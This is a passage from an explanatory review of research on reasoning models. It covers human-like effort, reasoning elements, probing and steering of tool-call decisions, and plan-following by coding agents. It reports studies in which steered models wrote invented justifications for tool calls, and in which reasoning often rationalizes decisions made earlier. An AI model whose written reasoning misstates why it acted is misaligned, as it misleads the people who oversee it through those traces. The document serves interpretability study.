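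Longer questions take longer to read, and in this study question length alone had a correlation of 0.67 with response time. After Arthur removed the effect of length, all eight models still correlated with people to some degree, from 0.55 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B down to 0.20 for DeepSeek V3, the only one that is not a reasoning model. R1 reached 0.33, but its lead over V3 was small enough to be due to chance, so the study can't show that training a model to reason makes its effort resemble a person's. A single run also seems to be a noisy measure. When Arthur averaged 25 runs of the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, with more randomness in its choice of words, its correlation rose from 0.41 to 0.55.

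The models and people also tended to get the same questions wrong. People were right 82.5% of the time on the questions R1 answered correctly and 47.8% of the time on the ones it missed. Arthur takes the shared errors as a sign that the models are reasoning about the problems rather than remembering answers. But some of the errors could come from the questions themselves. If most models and half the people reject the official answer, it may not be clearly better than the alternative. Alec's leap in front of the audience isn't an absurd explanation.

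De Varda told MIT News that a model writing out its reasoning is, in effect, talking to itself, but that the text often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right. He thinks the model's real computation probably happens in an abstract form without language, as he believes it does in people. On that view, the amount of text can measure effort even if its content is unreliable.

### Does the extra text do any work?

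Three critical letters followed in *PNAS*, the journal that published the study. In one, *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026) argued that if the tokens reflect human-like work, the model's answers should get better with more of them and worse with fewer. They ran GPT-OSS-120B on six of the tasks at several effort settings, including one with no written reasoning. Accuracy barely changed on five of the six tasks. The model also wrote about as much for sums with two-digit numbers as for those with one-digit numbers, while people took longer over the two-digit ones. Vankov and colleagues suggest that developers trained these models on examples in which harder problems came with longer solutions, and that the models reproduce this pattern without doing more work.

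The setting with no written reasoning matters most here. If the model can do most of these tasks without writing out its reasoning, the token count measures how much it writes, which may be far more than it needs. However, the problems were easy for current models. Han-yu Wang (2026) notes in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* that every reasoning model got essentially all the sums right in the original data. Each made only five to eight errors on the relational problems, so extra writing had little room to improve the scores.

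De Varda and colleagues replied that written reasoning is linked to accuracy and that its length varies with the main sources of difficulty in arithmetic. Hu and Wang tested the second point with 168 arithmetic problems and two GPT-OSS models. They compared addition with subtraction, problems with and without carrying, two numbers with three, and one-digit numbers with two-digit numbers. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more for the harder version. People took reliably longer over carrying when the problem was written in digits but not when it was written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same difference. A model that just wrote more for anything that looked difficult would be unlikely to match people this closely.

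The 48 comparisons are far from independent, because they reuse the same sums and two closely related models. They also record only which version got more text, not how much more. So they don't clearly contradict Vankov and colleagues, who used just 12 sums and could easily have missed a small difference.

Hu and Wang's main experiment is less convincing. They set the models' effort to low, medium and high and found almost the same correlations with people each time. They conclude that training fixes how a model distributes its effort over problems. But the settings hardly changed how much the models wrote on the sums and changed it only modestly on the other tasks. Hu and Wang write that a stable correlation is uninformative if the setting doesn't change the length of the text. Their statistical test for stability was also inconclusive.

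They also cite an earlier study, by Hu and other colleagues, that bears on Vankov and colleagues' explanation. The study included distilled models, which are smaller reasoning models trained to imitate the text of larger ones. These models still wrote long reasoning, but their average correlation with people's times was 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they had learned from. If the correlation came only from copying long solutions to hard problems, the distilled models should have kept most of it, since they learned by copying. Distilled models tend to be weaker, however, which may explain part of the drop.

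Hu had also written one of the critical letters, which suggested that the text may be "performative scaffolding", words that influence what the model writes next without representing what it computes. De Varda and colleagues answered that the text need not be faithful for its length to predict people's times, and that people's verbal reports don't clearly reveal their thinking either. The first point is correct. The second resembles a common argument, described in Jessica's (2026) blog post *The “humans are imperfect reporters too” defense*, that asking models for complete faithfulness sets a higher bar than we set for people. But people's mistakes about themselves, such as those of the shoppers with the stockings, are a reason to test both kinds of report, and they don't make a model's report as good as a person's.

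### Why the same difficulty is not the same process

The third letter, by Dujmović, compared a bird with a car to argue that two systems can behave alike without sharing a mechanism. De Varda and colleagues largely accept this and present the match as a fact that needs explaining.

Difficulty alone can produce such a match. Adding three numbers takes more steps than adding two by almost any method, so solvers with nothing in common except the task will all do more work on the longer sum. Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, call the assumption that tokens correspond to seconds a linking hypothesis, and they want researchers to defend it. They point out that a model can fit people's results well on average and still fail in exactly the conditions that an experiment was designed around. To learn about the process, a researcher needs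 problems that are hard for one method and easy for another. The open grids are one example, since they are trivial for a person but the small maze model mostly failed to solve them.

The two measures also include different things. A person's time stops when they answer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that R1 often goes through several rounds of checking after it has found the correct answer, and each round adds tokens. People double-check too, but nobody has shown that checking takes up a similar share of their time as it does of R1's tokens.

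Han-yu Wang reanalysed the released data and controlled for difficulty by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same problem. On the ARC puzzles, people who succeeded spent about a quarter longer than people who failed at the same puzzle, but the reasoning models' failed attempts were longer than their successful ones. Both groups still spent more effort on harder puzzles overall, which is why this difference could not be seen in the original correlation.

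Some of the people who failed apparently gave up early, while others worked hard and still got it wrong. The typical person made 16 changes to the grid in the fastest quarter of these failures and 79 in the slowest quarter. Giving up saves a person time, but a model gains nothing by stopping unless its training penalized long answers.

The stories about causes showed a similar contrast, although the difference among people was small enough that it could be due to chance. The relational problems fit this pattern less well. When Wang analysed people and models separately, successful attempts were longer in both groups, and the models' result reversed only when he analysed the two together. Each model made so few errors that neither result is strong evidence. In the ARC data, each model tried each puzzle only once, so the comparison is between different models and doesn't show that one model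 writes more when it fails than when it succeeds at the same puzzle. Still, unusually long reasoning may not be a sign of care, since in these data it went with failure more often than with success.

### Comparing the steps

Token counts don't measure what the text is about. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Kargupta, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared the reasoning steps. Kargupta, Li and colleagues collected about 192,000 pieces of written reasoning from 18 models that worked with text, images or sound, and 54 records of people thinking aloud.

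They drew up a list of 28 elements from research on human thinking and sorted them into four groups. The first group contains properties that reasoning should have throughout, such as logical coherence. The second covers managing one's own thinking, for example by choosing a strategy or noticing what one doesn't know. The third covers ways to organise knowledge, such as by cause, by time or in a hierarchy. The fourth contains operations such as checking a step, working backward from the goal or returning to an earlier point.

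They use the example of a child building a LEGO spaceship. The child decides to make the body first and then the wings and cockpit, which is goal management. When a wing won't attach, the child tries another piece. The wing collapses, so the child makes it shorter, which works, and then decides to build a plane the same way next time. Kargupta and colleagues labelled each record passage by passage, noting which elements occurred, where and in what order, and had people check the labels' quality.

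The labels describe text, in which some of the elements are hard to see. Kargupta and colleagues define conceptual processing, for instance, as working with abstract ideas before putting them into words, so a passage can only suggest that it happened. This uncertainty affects one of the main differences they report. The human records contained more conceptual processing and more abstraction, while the models more often listed surface details and moved forward one step at a time from the given facts.

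Models differed most clearly from people on loosely defined problems. According to The Decoder's *New study maps how AI models think*, models used a fairly wide range of elements on ordinary mathematics problems, but fell back on step-by-step processing and simple plausibility checks on moral dilemmas and open-ended case studies. Successful answers to these less defined problems tended instead to include features such as a hierarchy of ideas, a network of causes, reasoning backward from the goal and deliberate reframing, which appeared far more often in the human records.

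With only 54 human records, the comparison is better evidence about broad tendencies than about particular elements. People were also asked to think aloud, which could encourage them to describe their approach. Most reasoning models, however, learned to write whatever led to answers a program could check. Dilemmas have no such answers, so it isn't surprising that the habits from training transfer poorly to them.

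Kargupta and colleagues think researchers' choice of topics may be part of the problem. They reviewed 1,598 papers on reasoning in language models and found that 55% dealt with putting steps in sequence and 60% with breaking problems into parts. Only 16% dealt with self-awareness, meaning assessing what one knows and can do, and 8% with working backward.

### Giving models a better structure

If models can use the missing elements but seldom do, a prompt might get them to do so more often. Kargupta and colleagues looked for the order of elements associated with success on each type of problem and told the models to follow it. For a diagnosis problem, the prompt would tell the model to choose an approach, then consider what kinds of factors could be involved, and then work out how causes lead to effects.

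*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* offers some of the best evidence for prompting a model in human terms, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. The November 2025 version of the paper gives an improvement of up to 66.7% on complex problems, while the abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference, under the same title, gives up to 26.7%. Both figures are for the best case and don't show what a typical user should expect.

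The benefit also depended on the model. The Decoder reports that the gains were largest on dilemmas, diagnosis problems and case analysis, but that two of the weaker models, Hermes-3-Llama-3-8B and DeepScaleR-1.5B, got worse by more than 10% on average. On some well-structured tasks they lost up to 70% of their accuracy. Two others, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and OpenThinker-32B, improved in some categories and declined in others. Kargupta and colleagues conclude that only sufficiently capable models can use detailed guidance. They also write that the guidance left performance on well-structured problems unchanged, though this was evidently not true of every model.

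The vocabulary came from psychology, but the recommended sequences came from answers that had succeeded, and models wrote nearly all the reasoning in the study. The gains therefore don't prove that models do better when they think like people, who may or may not use the same sequences. Scores on moral dilemmas are also open to question, because someone has to judge the answers and may prefer a response that looks well organised.

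The result suggests that a general procedure can help a strong model with a messy problem. Bhambri and colleagues criticized a different practice, writing out detailed thoughts for one specific task. To find out whether the human-derived structure matters, researchers could compare the prompt with an equally long one that lists the same elements in an unhelpful order. If both gave the same improvement, the benefit would come from something simpler, such as getting the model to consider more possibilities.

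### "Wait" and "aha"

Some of the resemblance to people is stylistic. Reasoning models write "hmm", "interesting" and "wait a minute", and R1's "aha" is the most famous example. Kambhampati and colleagues object to reading "aha" as a sign of insight, and they compare this text to human scratch work with better spelling and formatting.

Words such as "wait" and "aha" do seem to be related to uncertainty. *Reasoning Theater*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, trained probes to predict a model's answer from its activations while it was still writing. On easier tasks, the model had often settled on an answer early and kept writing as though it were still deliberating. But "wait" and "aha" tended to occur in responses where the activations also suggested real uncertainty. Similarly, in Han-yu Wang's analysis of the ARC puzzles, failed attempts contained more hedges such as "wait",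 "actually" and "hmm" than successful attempts of the same length.

This weakens the claim that "aha" is empty, since the word can carry information about the model's state, but it doesn't show that the word helps. A model might write "wait" whenever it is uncertain and then continue with the same mistake. The higher number of hedges in failed attempts is consistent with this. On the relational problems, failed attempts had more repeated phrases rather than more hedges, so a model that is failing doesn't always write like a hesitant person.

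Models can develop a human style of reasoning without anyone writing examples for them. Tang, Cao and colleagues trained a trillion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, starting from a base model that had only learned to predict text. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), they list "anthropomorphism" among the behaviours that emerged, along with self-checking, parallel reasoning and what they call context anxiety. They describe these behaviours as optimal solutions that the model found by itself.

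That claim is stronger than the training results support. The base model had already learned from text in which people hesitate, exclaim and talk to themselves. The first stage of training then deliberately boosted rare tokens that occur in reasoning and gave more weight to longer correct answers. Since the reward depends on the answer, training reinforces any exclamation that happens to appear in a correct solution along with the calculation. It would discourage the exclamation if it usually led to wrong answers. The exclamation's survival therefore shows that it does little harm, but not that it is optimal.

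Deleting text is a more direct test, and one researcher told Quanta Magazine that much of what reasoning models write can be removed. For efficiency, Tang and colleagues kept the shortest correct solution to each problem after the first stage, had the model delete whatever it classified as redundant, and retrained the base model on the rest. To test style separately, researchers could delete only the human-sounding remarks, train one copy of the base model on the edited solutions and another on the originals, and compare their accuracy.

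Researchers could also intervene on a single answer by stopping a model from writing "wait" after an error and letting it continue without the word. If the model corrects the error just as often, "wait" was only a sign of a change already under way. If it corrects the error less often, writing the word helped it make the correction.

Even then, the model might not be using the word as a person does. The word could prompt a correction just because the model imitates human writing, where corrections often follow "wait". Researchers could check by training a model on text in which a meaningless symbol replaces "wait" before corrections. If the symbol worked equally well, the model would need a signal to reconsider, but that signal wouldn't have to be a word people use.

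## Tool calls decided before the reasoning is written

If a model's action is already determined when it starts writing, the action doesn't depend on the text, even though the text might look like careful deliberation. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, looked for such cases in agents' constant decisions about whether to call a tool or reply without one.

Their main set of requests was When2Call, a benchmark from Nvidia. Each item contains a user's request and a list of available tools, which may be empty. In about 57% of the items, the right response is to call a tool. In the others, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or explain that it can't help. A second set, from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), included both requests that an available tool could handle and requests that matched none of the tools. The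 researchers tested two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, which have about 4 billion and 9 billion parameters.

### Reading the decision early

Esakkiraja and colleagues let each model respond normally and recorded whether it called a tool. They then trained probes to predict this from the activations at a single token, starting with the last one before the reasoning. Each probe computes

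ŷ = σ(w · x)

where x is the activations at one layer, w is a set of weights learned from examples, and σ again turns the result into a probability.

They scored the probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen request for which the model called a tool than to a randomly chosen request for which it didn't. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Before the models had written any reasoning, the best probes scored above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and request set, and above 0.95 in three of them.

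About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the scores dropped, then climbed back to nearly 1 by its end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that thinking introduces uncertainty. The dip could also arise because each probe reads only a single token. Activations in the middle of a sentence may mostly concern the next few words, while the earlier information remains available at the end of the prompt. Most of the rhyming models similarly relied on information stored at an earlier word.

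The probe's predictions from before the reasoning agreed with those from its end more than 80% of the time, and the later predictions almost always matched the model's action. When the two differed, either the early prediction was wrong or the model's decision changed during the reasoning.

### Pushing the model towards a call

To find out whether the early signal influences the decision, the researchers steered the models with a difference between two averages, as Maar and colleagues did with rhymes:

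v = μ₊ − μ₋

Here μ₊ is the average of the activations just before the reasoning on requests where the model went on to call a tool, and μ₋ is the same average for requests where it did not. The subtraction removes what the two groups share. They then added a multiple of this vector to the model's activations h:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative α pushes it away. Each test used 100 new requests on which the model normally made the opposite decision. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed at the strongest setting.

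| Model and requests | Call suppressed | Call induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

A vector of similar size taken from an unrelated task, distinguishing true from false statements, changed none of the decisions. So the effect depends on the vector's direction, not just on disturbing the model.

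However, the researchers computed the vector at the moment before the reasoning but applied it while the model read the prompt and while it wrote. The push may therefore have worked by changing the reasoning itself. Their results suggest this. When Qwen3-4B answered When2Call requests without written reasoning, the same push suppressed only 18% of calls and induced 29%, compared with 49% and 62% when it reasoned. If the model had fully decided in advance, writing the reasoning should not have made it so much easier to steer. A cleaner test would change the activations only before the first written word.

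In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to "play baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that this tool can't play music and told the user so. Under steering, it made the same observation, wrote about possible things the user might want, and then wrote, "So the correct action is to set the volume to 100." It called the tool with that value. The experimenters had steered the model toward the call, but its written reasoning presents the call as an interpretation of what the user wanted.

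Esakkiraja and colleagues had two other language models compare the normal and steered responses. The two judges agreed on the category for 58 of the calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call. In 53 of these, the model invented support for the call, such as a missing value or a wish the user never expressed. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. The design partly explains the high share of inventions. If a request gives no good reason to call a tool, a model that calls one and explains itself has to invent a reason or ignore a problem.

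When the researchers suppressed calls, the models' reasoning more often became hesitant. When a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton, Qwen3-4B normally searched for one after five sentences of reasoning. Under steering, it wrote almost three times as much, questioned whether it also needed the name of the state, and asked the user instead of searching. In another case, steering made its reasoning about the weather in Quintana Roo 3.6 times as long, but it still made the same call.

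In every combination of model, request set and direction, the model normally wrote less reasoning on the requests where steering failed to change its decision. For calls induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the normal reasoning averaged 420 tokens where the decision changed and 158 where it didn't. Steering seems to have changed mainly the decisions that were already harder for the models, so a model's resistance to steering isn't good evidence that its reasoning protected the decision.

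### An early decision or an easy request?

If a user asks for the weather and the only tool reports the weather, anyone can predict the tool call without looking inside the model. A probe could score well just by detecting that the request matches the tool. The model has to represent this match to understand the prompt, whether or not it has chosen an action. Some When2Call requests come with no tools, so there is nothing to call, and BFCL deliberately includes requests that don't match the available tools.

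A classifier trained only on the words of the prompt would be the obvious baseline for the probe, but Esakkiraja and colleagues don't report one. They could also have looked separately at the model's mistakes, where the probe should predict the mistaken action if it detects the model's decision and the sensible action if it detects only the request.

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* that a single word in a request can determine whether a model calls a tool. They gave Qwen3-8B coding tasks with its written reasoning turned off. The model began with a tool call when the request used a verb such as "write", and with ordinary text when it used one such as "discuss". They kept 500 pairs of prompts in which changing the verb switched the response, averaged the difference in activations over 300 of them, and tested the resulting vector on the other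 200. Adding the vector at a single layer, at the last token of the prompt, produced a tool call on every "discuss"-type request. Subtracting it stopped the tool call on every "write"-type request.

After it was rescaled, the same vector worked on every test request for web searches, database queries and emails, while a random vector of the same size had no effect. In long conversations with many tools, the vector caused calls at 70.0% of the points where the model would have replied in text, and stopped 36.7% of the calls the model would have made. Gong and colleagues found similar vectors in seven models, although the one for Granite-3.3-8B transferred less well to new tasks.

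They also found that the prompt's format gives the model a strong tendency to call tools. With a neutral request, the average probability of a call was 0.85, and a verb like "discuss" lowered it to 0.004. When they removed the template that shows how to write a tool call, the probability fell almost to zero even for neutral requests. So on these tasks the model calls a tool unless something in the request suppresses the call, and it doesn't need to write out its reasoning first. This doesn't show what happens to the decision when the model does reason first.

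A less precise vector may also explain some of the cases that did not flip in the earlier experiment. Gong and colleagues' vector for Qwen3-4B had a strong effect without written reasoning, while Esakkiraja and colleagues' vector changed at most 29% of that model's decisions in the same mode. The two experiments also used different requests, so the vectors may not account for the whole difference.

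*Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) also reports early signals. In nearly every model tested, probes at most layers and positions could predict whether the model would call a tool. The correlations there were 0.4 or higher, so many of the predictions were far from certain. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that probes could predict a model's final answer before any reasoning, with a score above 0.9 on most tasks, and that steering along the probe's direction changed more than half of the answers.

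### Is the probe reading the next word?

A probe can also predict an answer correctly by detecting the word the model is about to write. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used puzzles with several candidate answers to distinguish this from detecting a decision. They examined Qwen3.5-4B's activations at the token just before it first mentioned a wrong candidate, when it had not yet named the right one. From the same activations, one probe identified the candidate about to appear 96.6% of the time, while another identified the eventual answer only 22.1% of the time, close to the 18.6% expected from guessing.

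They then replaced the activations at that token with activations from just before a different candidate's name. The model then wrote that other name in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%.

This problem can't explain the early tool-call signal, since the model usually wrote hundreds of tokens between that point and the call. But it makes the near-perfect scores at the end of the reasoning less interesting, because by then the model is about to act and has often written down what it will do.

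Han and colleagues also found a case that fits an early decision better. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, a probe could often predict the model's final answer before the reasoning mentioned any of the options. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time, so its predictions did not just reflect the correct answer to the question. The tool-call study lacks such evidence, although Han and colleagues probed the model during its reasoning, not before it.

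In a separate test on such questions, they probed the model at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning. The probe identified the eventual answer 26.6% of the time, barely better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This conflicts with the high scores in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, but the studies used different probes and prompts, so one method might miss a decision that another would detect.

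### A decision that appears late

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) ran the comparison that the tool-call study omitted, against the prompt's text, and found almost no early decision. In its task, a model follows a group conversation and decides at each point whether to speak or stay silent. For example, it might speak up if the group has accepted a wrong deadline. Speaking is the right choice at only about 13% of the points, and a few words of the conversation are rarely enough to decide.

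Before Qwen3-8B began its reasoning, a probe on its activations predicted its decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A simple classifier given only the words of the conversation scored 0.631, so the activations added little. The probe's score stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then reached 0.976 at the end.

The final rise is weaker evidence than the low scores before it, since the model may have just written its conclusion and the probe could be detecting it in that text. The low scores come from 196 examples and four positions within the reasoning, so they can't show exactly when the decision formed. When Mendi and Bent used complete conversations instead of three-line extracts, they also found a modest early signal beyond what the words provided, though the decision was still much easier to detect after the reasoning.

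They compared this model with a version of Qwen3-8B that they had trained to give its decision without reasoning first. A probe at the end of the prompt predicted that version's decision with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a prediction from the prompt's words alone. This shows that the method can find a decision when there is one, and that the prompt's words alone do not reveal it. However, training had changed the second version, so this does not compare the same model with and without reasoning. The original model did badly without reasoning and chose to speak at 98.9% of the points where it should have stayed silent.

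Before the reasoning began, though, the probes could often predict what kind of contribution the conversation called for, such as correcting a fact or defining a term. They were right about half the time with five kinds to choose from, and were less accurate by the end of the reasoning. Apparently the model recognized the situation first and decided later whether to speak. A person can likewise notice a colleague's mistake before deciding whether to interrupt.

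Mendi and Bent also tested whether the content of the reasoning affects the decision. Cutting the reasoning off halfway changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of the same length changed 40.3%, mostly because the model defaulted to speaking. The first half of the real reasoning therefore preserved about 13 percentage points more of the original decisions than filler did. This effect is modest, but it is hard to explain if the reasoning only justified a choice the model had already made.

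### When a model settles on its answer

Researchers can do without probes and interrupt the model instead. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut the reasoning off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately and measured its confidence. They used mathematics, logic and science problems. If pᵢ is the confidence after sentence i, the change that sentence brings is

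Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

The sentence with the largest increase is called the commitment boundary. Every piece of reasoning has one by definition, but the increase there is usually abrupt. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest increase was typically 4.6 times the next largest.

Where the boundary fell depended more on the model than on the problems. Google's Gemma 4 26B typically settled on its answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Both often kept hedging and rechecking the answer afterwards. Before the boundary, the models sometimes gave a confident answer and later dropped it, so at least some of the early text recorded a real change.

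Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics. The answer stayed the same in 61% of runs when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the boundary, and in 95% when they changed a fifth of those after it. When they changed half of the later numbers, the answer stayed the same in only 72% of runs, so their conclusion that the later text has little or no influence on the answer is too strong. The comparison was also somewhat biased towards that conclusion, because when they altered the earlier text they removed everything after the boundary, which left the model no later text to help it recover.

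The study included only problems where reasoning helped. It dropped those the model answered correctly without reasoning, which are the cases where a model is most likely to have its answer from the start. It also did not test agents.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* applies a similar method to an agent. GPT-OSS-20B moved through a grid with a key and a locked door, as in the study by Arghal and colleagues. The researchers interrupted its reasoning at many points and forced it to choose between the four possible moves. During the first tenth of the reasoning, the move it eventually made had an average probability of 0.35, not much above the 0.25 expected from guessing. In the last quarter, that average was 0.92. The model changed its preferred move six times on average before settling on one, typically about halfway through.

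A reader would not have noticed when the model's choice settled. In 753 decisions, the researchers could identify a sentence in which the model stated its choice. By then, the move it would have made if interrupted and forced to choose had almost always settled, typically 523 tokens earlier. The text in between still looked undecided.

New text could still change the model's move after it had settled on one. When the researchers inserted a sentence recommending the model's second choice, the model always switched if it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7. Even at 0.95 or above, it switched in 62.5% of cases. By contrast, adding a steering vector to the last 12 tokens of the reasoning produced the intended move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than a random vector did, even though a probe could estimate from those tokens how decided the model was.

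The gap in the paper's title is the difference between what the model seems to know and what it does. For a chosen move a, the researchers define it as

R = max E[g(a′)] − E[g(a)]

Here g is the estimated value to the model of the position a move leads to, E is the average over the positions the model might believe it is in, as suggested by a probe, and the maximum is over all four moves. If the best move has an expected value of 3 and the model picks one worth 2, the gap is 1. The average gap fell from 0.467 before the reasoning to 0.268 after it. The reasoning seems to have helped the model act on information it already had. The improvement did not come from a clearer picture of the grid, since the probes became worse at reading the model's position over the same period.

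The size of the gap is uncertain because the researchers had to infer the values from the model's own moves. Their estimates predicted only 29.2% of new moves before the reasoning and 45.2% after it. Three failures show the problem more directly, because in each the model correctly answered that a wall blocked the way it had chosen but had still tried to go there.

### When the text leads and when it follows

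The studies tested different kinds of decisions, so their findings conflict less than their titles suggest. When the prompt nearly determines the choice, as it does for many tool calls, models often show an early preference, and their reasoning then tends to justify it. On the grid and in the group conversations, the prompt contained the information the model needed but did not make the right action obvious, and the model formed its decision as it wrote. Mathematics problems that a model can't solve without reasoning belong in the same category. Even in these cases, much of the text may come after the decision, since models often keep writing once they have decided.

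Decisions about whether to refuse a harmful request seem to fall in between. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that once a model had written a fifth of its reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision. The paper acknowledges that some requests are clear enough to decide immediately, but concludes that current models' reasoning mostly rationalizes a choice they have already made. In its tests, reasoning still changed some decisions. It made three of the models more likely to comply and GPT-OSS-20B more likely to refuse, but didn't make any of them consistently better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

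Even when a model favors an action before it writes any reasoning, the reasoning can still lead it to a worse one. In *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied models that drive cars or control robot arms from camera images. When they replaced a driving model's reasoning with incorrect reasoning, without changing the image, its navigation score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. Stronger models did better when Lin and colleagues trained them to choose the action first and explain it afterwards. The training also differed in other ways, so the order alone may not account for the improvement. But a model that can choose well from the image gains little from writing its reasoning first, and mistakes in that reasoning can mislead it.

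None of these experiments used the largest current models, whose activations outsiders can't inspect. Larger models can often work out more before they write anything, so they may make more of their decisions in advance. But people also give them harder tasks, and on those the models may still need to write down intermediate results before deciding.

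## Written plans and what coding agents do with them

A written plan has to influence many decisions, including some that an agent makes long after it has read or written the plan. Developers rely on this when they put a plan in a coding agent's prompt. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) changed the plan and recorded what the agents did, to test whether such plans work. They analysed 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a program that lets a language model read files, edit code and run commands to fix bugs in real software.

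The standard plan for a coding agent fixing a bug is to navigate to the relevant code, reproduce the bug by writing a test that fails, patch the code, and validate the patch by running that test and writing new ones. SWE-agent includes this plan in its prompt but does not enforce it. As a run goes on, the input fills up with file contents and error messages, and the plan becomes a smaller part of it.

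Most of the runs used the 500 real issues from the code-sharing site GitHub in the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. The models were GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek's V3 and R1, and Devstral-small, a model specialized in coding. Liu and colleagues also tried seven alternatives to the standard plan. One gave no plan, one left out reproduction, and one left out validation. Another added runs of the project's existing tests at the start and end, and another added a summary of the changes at the end. The last two alternatives were moving the patch before reproduction and repeating the standard plan every five steps.

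### Scoring a run against its plan

A program assigned each action to a phase. Liu and colleagues then calculated three scores and combined them:

coverage = |Φ ∩ L| / |Φ|

order = k / |Φ|

fidelity = |Φ| / |Φ ∪ L|

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

Here Φ is the set of phases in the plan, L is the set of phases in the run, and the bars give the number of members in a set. Coverage is the share of planned phases that occurred, and fidelity falls when the agent adds phases that were not in the plan. The value k is the largest number of planned phases whose first occurrences follow the plan's order. Compliance is the geometric mean of the three scores, so a low score on any of them lowers it.

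In one run, the agent wrote tests in its first four steps, began to look through the code at step 5, edited it at step 8 and validated the edit at step 10. In the order navigate, reproduce, patch, validate, the phases first occur at steps 5, 1, 8 and 10. Removing the 5 leaves three numbers in increasing order, so k is 3 and the order score is 3/4. Coverage is 1, and if the agent added no phases, its compliance is the cube root of 0.75, or 0.91, although it did not fix the bug.

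Another agent navigated, patched and submitted without testing anything. It covered two of the four phases, and its order score is also 2/4 because a missing phase lowers both scores. With no extra phases, its compliance is 0.63. The measure therefore penalizes skipping a phase more than doing the phases in the wrong order. It also penalizes running the project's existing tests, which Liu and colleagues consider useful. An agent that does this in addition to carrying out the whole plan has a fidelity of 4/5 and a compliance of 0.93, and Devstral-small did almost exactly that.

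### Plans and habits

With the standard plan, Devstral-small solved 64.8% of the issues, GPT-5 mini 56.3%, R1 39.4% and V3 38.4%. On the issues they solved, their average compliance with the plan was 0.92, 0.75, 0.76 and 0.83, respectively. All except Devstral-small often skipped reproducing the bug. GPT-5 mini tended to skip this step on easy issues, where the report often already pointed to the bug, and followed the plan more closely on harder ones.

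Devstral-small and R1 followed the plan more closely when they solved the issue than when they failed. For the other two models the difference could easily be due to chance, and GPT-5 mini followed the plan more closely when it failed. Even a reliable difference doesn't show that following the plan led to success, since an agent that gets stuck on a hard bug may never reach validation.

Removing the plan is a better test of its influence. Devstral-small still went through the four phases, mostly in the standard order, so its high compliance largely reflects what it would have done anyway. GPT-5 mini also kept to much of the plan, though it often skipped the reproduction phase, while the DeepSeek models mostly only navigated and patched. All four models solved fewer issues without the plan. The drop was small for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini but large for DeepSeek-R1, which had followed the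 plan least closely. Liu and colleagues infer that a plan can help an agent choose its next step even if the agent doesn't follow it properly.

When the prompt told Devstral-small to patch the code before writing a reproduction test, it still wrote the test first. Its order score on the issues it solved was 0.75. An agent that followed the old plan perfectly would get the same score against the new one, because its steps, numbered as in the new plan, would first occur in the order 1, 3, 2, 4. V3 often went straight from navigating to patching, as the new plan required, but it also did this without a plan. So the written order seems to have had little effect on either model.

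Leaving a phase out had more effect. When the plan omitted reproduction, Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced bugs less consistently than with no plan, and both solved notably fewer issues. They may have treated the omission as an instruction to skip the phase, as a person might. GPT-5 mini also did much worse when the plan omitted validation, which it uses to catch its own wrong patches. Liu and colleagues conclude that an incomplete plan can be worse than no plan.

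The better evidence that an incomplete plan does harm comes from Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini. R1 appears to support this conclusion most strongly, but its results are unreliable. When the plan omitted reproduction, R1 wrote its tool calls as plain text instead of in the required format on 349 issues, and repeated errors of this kind ended its runs. The same thing happened on 413 issues when Liu and colleagues only asked for a summary at the end. A request for a final summary shouldn't make a bug harder to find, so these failures probably come from how R1 formats its output and are weak evidence about the effect of plans.

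Adding sensible phases to the plan did not help. V3 solved fewer issues when the plan included running the existing tests first, apparently because the long test output distracted it with problems in the test environment. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini already ran such tests without being told, and their results hardly changed. Asking for a summary also had little effect on any model except R1.

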